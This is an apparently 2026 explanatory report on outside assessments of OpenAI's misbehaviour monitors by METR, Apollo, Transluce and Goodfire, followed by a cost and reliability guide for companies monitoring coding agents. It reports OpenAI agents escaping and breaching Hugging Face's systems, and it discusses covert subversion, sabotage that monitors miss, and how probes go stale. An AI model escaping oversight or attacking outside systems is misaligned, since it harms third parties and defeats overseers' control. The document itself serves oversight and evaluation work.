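| Materials | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documentation | Internal models and systems, including signals from inside models during training |
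| Staff contact | Staff OpenAI has approved in advance | Not specified | Staff OpenAI has approved in advance | Goodfire researchers work inside OpenAI |
| Publication | Two reports | Not specified | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings, as the work progresses |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. METR's assessment therefore examines how misbehaviour develops as well as whether the finished model misbehaves. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed.

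OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which OpenAI intends to be broader than the summer pilot. They had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements. It could be the most useful of the planned assessments for readers interested in monitors, but it is also the least certain.

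Transluce will study OpenAI's tests instead of its monitors. The tests still matter for detection rates, because a monitor can only be shown to work on the kinds of misbehaviour that the tests include. The intended second assessment would also cover how OpenAI uses test results in deciding whether to release a model.

Lack of time may limit these assessments as much as lack of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they described as much worse than those of human researchers. Apollo's six people will have far longer, but they will also have to examine training data, tests and internal use.

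As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included the summer pilot but nothing from the new agreements. This is unsurprising because Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027, if the work began when OpenAI announced it.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will test four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

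- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

One of Apollo's reports will cover training, and the other will cover tests, internal use and detectability.

The claim about detectability matters most for monitors, and the claim about internal use depends on it. Detecting no attempts at subversion is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught one. If a model made three attempts and the monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each, there would be a 12.5% chance of no alarm. With a 90% chance of catching each, that would fall to 0.1%. A report that found no attempts would therefore be much stronger evidence if it also gave a detection rate.

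Measuring that rate is difficult because it requires examples of subversion. OpenAI will give Apollo records of behaviour its systems flagged, but a monitor will do well on cases it has already caught. Apollo also needs traffic that raised no alarm, such as the random 5% that OpenAI's internal system sends to a reviewer, though this sample may contain no subversion.

Apollo could instead create examples by training or instructing a model to misbehave. But as with Anthropic's sleeper agents, planted misbehaviour may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises naturally, so a high detection rate would support a weaker claim than the one OpenAI wants to test.

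"Detectable" also needs a precise meaning. A person who already suspects a model might find evidence of subversion in its written reasoning after a day's work, while an automatic monitor with a threshold low enough to catch the same case might raise thousands of false alarms. To show that a monitor works in practice, Apollo would have to report who or what detected the subversion and how many harmless sessions were also flagged.

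### Redaction and attestation

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It can't ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

The rule still lets OpenAI ask for many removals, because unfavourable findings about monitors are often confidential for good reasons. If Apollo found a kind of sabotage that the monitors usually missed, a full description would help anyone who wanted to repeat it. OpenAI could properly ask Apollo to remove the description, and readers would then have to accept Apollo's judgment of how serious the problem was.

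Apollo published the scores and code for its own deception probes, which allowed the UK's AI Security Institute to find an apparent threshold error that had raised the detection rate. If a report on OpenAI's monitors contained a similar error, and OpenAI had removed the scores, outsiders could not find it. One solution would be for OpenAI to let a second assessor recompute the figures inside the company.

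Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it in an official statement. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitor's logs. If the logs no longer existed, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

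There is a reasonable case for this rule. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement is better evidence than an anonymous remark because the company can be held to it. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over information that outsiders can't easily confirm. Any refusals in the final reports therefore deserve attention, especially if they all concern the same monitor.

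OpenAI also influences what Apollo hears. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, even if the employee approached Apollo first. An employee who wanted to report a problem privately might therefore say nothing. Mother Jones reports that, according to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulties, security risks or intellectual property. The reports will at least list the questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

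### The dispute over employee-like access

Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with access like its employees', and in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of these promises.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. In many cases, OpenAI must also approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, according to the blog thezvi.

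Some of the strongest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. They dispute this. They have reason to be angry with the company, but Korbak has direct experience of how it works with outside investigators.

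OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, which is a real risk because the same few organisations assess several rival developers.

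The industry has no agreed standard, as OpenAI rightly says, but there were examples of broader access. In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. That month, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff office space, hardware and access to internal tools, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic told its employees they should share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model designs. This "employee-like" access still has limits, and its value will depend on what METR can publish.

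An assessor can measure a monitor's detection rate without access to Slack, but Slack messages could show that staff had stopped reading the alarms, or that everyone knew a monitor failed on long sessions. The critics' case about missing access is therefore stronger for claims about how OpenAI uses its monitors day to day than for claims about how accurately the monitors classify a fixed set of examples.

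Nathan Calvin criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow, but he considers the four collaborations reasonable as a first step. The later assessments will show whether OpenAI also treats them as a first step.

### Goodfire as vendor and assessor

Goodfire, whose commercial monitors run on Kimi K3, will use its interpretability platform to study OpenAI's models during training. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese-language news report, describes the focus as "model forensics", which means examining a model's internal computations to find known risks and unusual behaviour that other monitors might miss. This agreement concerns activations more directly than the other three.

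It also looks the least like an independent assessment. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. That may do more for safety than a public report would, since those researchers can fix the problems. But thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and a customer shouldn't treat it as outside confirmation that OpenAI's monitors are reliable.

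Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results, because a success at OpenAI would help it sell the same platform to others. It may be tempted to publish the cases in which its probes found a problem and leave out those in which they found nothing or did no better than a text monitor. Apollo has a similar interest, since it sells Watcher, a monitor that works with OpenAI's Codex. But Apollo has committed to two public reports on stated questions, while Goodfire can choose what to publish as the work progresses.

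OpenAI and Goodfire have also discussed an acquisition. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer while staff were trying to understand the company's security incidents. The talks ended without a deal. According to IT之家's summary of the report, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers. The proposed price was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion.

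An assessor that might later receive billions of dollars from the company it assesses has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with that company. The talks don't show that Goodfire would hide a bad result, and turning down the offer is some evidence that it values its independence. Goodfire also has a much smaller financial tie that could lead it to favor OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which invested $1 million in it in 2025.

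Goodfire could make its findings more convincing by publishing a comparison of its probes with a monitor that reads text, on a fixed set of training runs, including failures. A different assessor should choose the runs and label the bad behaviour. Goodfire should also disclose whether OpenAI used the same probes to change the training, because that use could make them less reliable as monitors.

### Terms that affect how far to trust a report

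Before relying on an embedded assessment, a reader should find out who chose the questions. If the company chose them, the report can be truthful and still leave out the company's weakest point. METR has some protection against this because it will study OpenAI's largest run. OpenAI can't easily dismiss that run as unimportant, and couldn't easily have picked it for being unusually clean. For smaller runs or monitors, the assessor could choose at random from a complete list. The reader should also check that later marketing claims stay within what the assessment covered. For example, a favourable report on OpenAI's internal agents wouldn't justify telling the bank that its customer-facing assistant has an "independently tested" monitor.

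The power to redact matters less if the assessor can tell readers how it was used. METR states at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This statement reveals no secrets, but it lets readers know that they aren't missing a finding that would change the result. A contract should guarantee the assessor's right to publish such a statement, or to say that it can't make one.

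The contract should also name someone other than the company to settle disagreements over what is confidential. Otherwise the assessor's only real threat is to withdraw, which could lose it access to the next model.

Finally, the assessor should retest the fixes. OpenAI may have patched every gap it says it has, but a patch can block the reported attack and miss a slightly different one. The assessor should repeat the original attacks and then try new variations. If 20 independently chosen variations all failed, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of similar attacks would still work. With 60, the figure would fall to about 5%. A retest might take a few days, and the assessor could publish the number of attempts and successes without describing the attacks.

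## Choosing a monitor and keeping it valid

A hypothetical software company runs its coding agent on an open-weight model. The agent handles ten million exchanges a month, or 2.4 million sessions a year at an average of 50 exchanges per session. The company wants to know when someone uses the agent for hacking, and when the agent itself cheats or exceeds its instructions.

An organization whose agent runs on an open model can build a monitor from open tools or buy one that runs where the model is hosted. To rely on a developer's own monitors, it would have to move the agent to a closed model.

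| | Build from open tools | Buy from a vendor | Rely on a closed model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of thresholds | Complete | Whatever the contract allows | None |
| Exposure of private data | None outside the company, if it runs the model itself | The host and perhaps the vendor process the company's code | The developer processes the company's code |
| Staffing | Engineers, people to label examples, people to read alarms | Someone to test the monitor, people to read alarms | Almost none for the developer's monitor |
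| Speed of deployment | Probably months | Probably days for a ready-made monitor | Immediate, apart from changing models |
| Evidence before purchase | Studies of similar probes, then the company's own tests | The vendor's figures and a pilot | The developer's reports |
| Ease of leaving | The company keeps everything | It keeps the model but may lose the probes | It loses the model and the monitor together |

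Privacy promises can conflict with monitoring. Baseten now also offers Kimi K3 through Microsoft's Foundry platform, with no storage of prompts or responses and a choice of US or global data zones. That protects the company's source code, but someone has to read a flagged session to judge an alarm. The company would therefore need to keep its own logs. Baseten's announcement doesn't mention Goodfire's monitors. The company should ask whether the monitors work on Foundry, and whether a suspicious session stays in the chosen zone when the second model reads it.

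Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that independent auditors found no exceptions and that the full report is available on request. A buyer can use this security audit to judge how Goodfire protects data, but it doesn't cover how many attacks the monitors catch.

Developers publish little evidence even about the monitors they run on their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found information only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag invented attacks, but later stages can discard those alarms before a person sees them. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but this result would be easy to achieve if employees notice only obvious cases.

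### The break-even point

One press account put the cost of Goodfire's monitor at $185 per million exchanges. At that rate, the company's 120 million exchanges a year would cost $22,200. If building and maintaining its own monitor took $100,000 of staff time a year, the two options would cost the same at about 540 million exchanges a year (100,000 / 185). The company has less than a quarter of that volume, so buying looks much cheaper.

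However, the $185 is a reported running cost, and a customer may pay more. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, puts the price of Silico at $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers and says Goodfire's staffed research projects can cost seven figures. Neither is a price for the monitors. API Evangelist's *Goodfire* lists a pricing plan but no amounts. The company should check the pricing page on Goodfire's website before asking for a written quote that includes the second model.

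With staff costs *S*, a vendor's price *v* per million exchanges and the company's own running cost *h* per million, the break-even volume in millions is

N = S / (v − h)

*h* is close to zero for the probe alone. Gao found that saving one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to single requests and a 0.067% delay when the model processed eight requests at once. Adding a second-stage language model would make *h* larger.

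| Assumptions | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|
| $100,000 of staff time, vendor's price $185, no running cost in-house | 541 million exchanges |
| The same, but the company's second stage costs $50 per million | 741 million |
| The same as the first row, but the vendor charges $370 | 270 million |
| The same as the first row, but the vendor charges 3.4 cents per session | 147 million |
| $30,000 of staff time, vendor's price $185 | 162 million |
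| $300,000 of staff time, vendor's price $185 | 1.6 billion |

The 3.4-cent price comes from the other press account of the launch. At that price the company would pay $81,600 a year, and the choice would be close. The $100,000 figure is equally uncertain. It is probably too low for a model as large as Kimi K3 and may be too high for a small model the company already runs itself.

### False alarms can cost more than the monitor

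If the monitor flags 5.5% of harmless sessions, the company will get about 132,000 false alarms a year. Reading them at five minutes each and $60 an hour would cost $660,000, about 30 times the $22,200 for monitoring. Each percentage point of the false-positive rate adds $120,000, which is more than the assumed cost of building in-house. A second model that cleared 98% of the false alarms would reduce the cost of reading to about $13,200. The company should compare the false-positive rates of complete systems before comparing prices.

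In *Beyond the Prompt*, the cloud data company Snowflake used its own internal data to test a monitor that reads the record of each agent session. Snowflake reviewed 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 cases of misuse or of an agent exceeding its task. Another 561 were authorised engineering and security work, and the rest were unclear or unconfirmed. The reviewers examined the original request, the agent's actions and any evidence of permission. If each review took 20 minutes, the work came to almost ten hours per confirmed case.

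A better probe might not have helped. The session usually doesn't record whether a manager approved a security test, so the agent's activations can't contain that information either. Giving reviewers access to work tickets and staff roles might save more time than changing monitors.

### Why probes go stale

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. If the company changes the model, the probe still produces scores, but they become less reliable without triggering an error message.

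The three-activation example from the start shows how this happens. The probe had weights (0.6, 0, −0.2) and a constant of −0.22, so a text with activations (0.7, 0.4, 0.2) scored 0.16, which is above zero and therefore classified as bad. Suppose further training changes the text's activations to (0.4, 0.7, 0.2). The score falls to −0.02, and the probe now classifies the text as harmless. The model may still distinguish bad texts from harmless ones, but partly through the second activation, which the probe ignores.

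Gao cites *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), which measured this effect. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and requests the model should refuse. Duan then changed the models and retested the unchanged probes on the same examples.

The two main kinds of change were quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and fine-tuning, which trains it further on new examples. Duan fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The company can keep the LoRA weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA trains the same kind of added weights on a quantised model.

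| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning was therefore far riskier than quantisation. The QLoRA and LoRA results aren't quite comparable, because Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, while the LoRA rows also include general and privacy training.

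The damage also depended on which property a probe detected. Across all changes, 57% of the personal-data probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. These shares include quantisation, which did little harm. Duan's totals imply that after fine-tuning alone, 82% to 86% of the personal-data probes lost that much. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning trained the models to handle personal data differently. But safety training changed how the models refuse requests, and the refusal probes mostly survived it. A company therefore can't assume that a probe still works, or has failed, based only on whether the new training concerned the property it detects.

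A monitor that checks a coding agent for cheating has to read what the agent does, but in a small additional test, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. QLoRA also did the most damage in the middle layers, where many developers place their probes.

The study's 2,520 results come from only two small models and four datasets, and many are from nearly identical probes, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent results. If quantisation raised every score by the same amount, AUROC wouldn't change, but more harmless sessions would exceed a fixed threshold. A company that quantises its model should still check how many sessions the monitor flags.

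### Repairing a probe, and when to replace it

Stale probes are often easy to repair. In 42 cases Duan trained a new probe on the changed model and typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the signal was still there. A cheaper repair needs no labels. The company runs the same ordinary texts through the old and new models, saves both sets of activations, and finds a matrix *A* that converts the new activations *h′* into something close to the old ones. The old probe then computes

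score = w·(Ah′) + b

The company can combine *w* and *A* into one new list of weights, so the repaired probe costs no more to run.

This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although Duan's standard was lenient. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the loss or raised the AUROC above 0.70. The results were better than that, with personal-data probes that had lost 0.13–0.15 AUROC returning to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The method requires the old model, so the company should keep a copy until the repaired probe has passed its tests.

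Duan didn't test a new model release, which can change much more than a LoRA update. Kimi users soon faced this problem. Weeks after Goodfire launched its monitors for Kimi K3, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* in The Indian Express. Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training data, and reported that the new model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions.

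Removing that material could change the activations that a hacking probe reads. If the layers of both models have the same width, the K3 probe would still run on K3.1 Pro and return plausible-looking scores. A customer should not rely on the K3 detection rate for K3.1 Pro until someone tests the monitor on the new model.

### Who can notice and repair the loss

A company that builds its own monitor has the best chance of keeping it valid. It knows when it fine-tunes the model, can run the old and new versions side by side, and has the activations it needs to repair the monitor. But nobody else will notice if its engineers forget to retest.

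On a hosted service, the host may quantise the model differently or change its software without telling the customer. The customer can detect changes in the monitor's behaviour by sending the same test sessions every month and comparing the scores, but only someone with access to the activations can repair the probe. The contract should therefore require the vendor to repair it within a set time. If the customer fine-tunes K3 and uploads its own version, it should ask the vendor to test the monitor on that version, because the vendor's published figures don't cover it.

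Customers of a closed model can rarely detect the loss and cannot repair it. The model's developer can do both, but customers have to trust that the classifiers for a new model work as well as the old ones.

### A retest schedule

The company should set aside fixed test sessions, for example 200 bad ones and 1,000 harmless ones, and never use them for training or setting thresholds. It should save every session's score from the first run.

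| When | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Submit a few known bad sessions and record the share of traffic flagged | The monitor is off, or its alarms aren't reaching anyone |
| Every month | Run the whole collection through the live service | The host or vendor changed something without notice |
| Before any change to the model, its compression, the software that runs it or the probe | Run the collection on the old and new versions | The probe has gone stale |
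| Every three months | Check the threshold on recent harmless sessions, and test recent bad ones separately | The company's own work has changed |
| After a missed incident | Replay it, with variations | The repair works only on the original case |

Testing the monitor on the same sessions each time makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose it first catches 186 of 200 bad sessions, then only 176 after an update, because it misses 12 that it used to catch and catches two that it used to miss. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The same drop between two different sets of 200 sessions would be much weaker evidence that the monitor got worse, since the second set might have been harder.

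The whole collection contains about 60,000 exchanges, so a monthly run would add about $11 at the reported $185 per million, not counting the cost of running the model. A new model version should also perform the original tasks itself, as in the blind test, so that the company can label the resulting sessions.

OpenAI has published an example of a replay, in which it ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had expanded the system because of this incident, so the replay is weak evidence about different attacks. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors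 for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the attack began, which is a simpler failure than a stale probe. The daily test in the schedule is there to catch this kind of mistake.

### Combining the routes

The company can buy a monitor and keep a simple probe of its own to check it. It might run its probe on a random 1% of sessions, about 2,000 a month, and have someone read the sessions where the two monitors disagree. Sessions that only the company's probe flags may show what the vendor's monitor misses.

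Running a second copy of Kimi K3 for this would be expensive. The company could instead put its probe on a small sidecar model that reads the same text, as Rakuten does. The sidecar's activations don't change when the host updates K3, so the two monitors are unlikely to become invalid at the same time. But the sidecar reads only K3's text, so agreement between the monitors doesn't prove that K3 is behaving well.

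A vendor can also release part of its monitor. Goodfire published a full paper with its post on reward hacking, which gives customers a starting point for building their own probe if the service closes. Scores on a fixed set of cases would let customers check the published rates, and a copy of the probe weights would be even more useful. If the vendor doesn't want to share the weights, it could deposit them with a third party, who would release them if the vendor withdrew the product.

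Using an open-weight model with a vendor's monitor is also a mixed arrangement, and it may be the most practical one for this company. If the monitor performs poorly, the company can switch it off or move K3 to another host, and its agent will still work.

### When a text monitor is enough

A company with little traffic may not need to read activations. The cheaper text monitor in the first press account cost $5,420 per million exchanges. At 100,000 exchanges a month, that is about $6,500 a year, far less than the cost of the staff time needed to build a probe. At 1.5 million exchanges a month, the text monitor would cost about $100,000 a year. At ten million, checking every exchange would cost about $650,000 a year, but the company could check a random 5% for about $33,000 if it only wanted to know how common a problem was.

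Text monitors also suit problems that leave a clear record, such as an agent deleting files or sending a password to an outside server. Help Net Security's *Agent Beacon* (2026) describes a free logging tool that records the commands, file changes and tool calls of several coding agents on a company's own machines. The tool has an MIT licence and can remove private content, but it keeps full records by default. Beacon provides the logs for a monitor, but the company still has to write the rules or choose a model to judge the sessions.

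For the company with ten million exchanges a month, the choice between buying and building a monitor depends mainly on who runs its model. If a hosting firm runs Kimi K3 for it, buying is reasonable, provided the complete system passes a pilot on the company's own sessions with few enough false alarms. If the company runs a smaller model itself and fine-tunes it every few weeks, building is more attractive even at a higher cost, because its engineers can repair the probe after each update. Building is also more attractive if the company's code can't leave its machines, or if it wants to detect something that no vendor's monitor covers.

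The company has little reason to move to a closed model just for the developer's monitors, because it would give up control of the thresholds and most of its ability to test the monitors. If it prefers a closed model for other reasons, it can use those monitors for the dangers they cover and add a text monitor for the other dangers it cares about.
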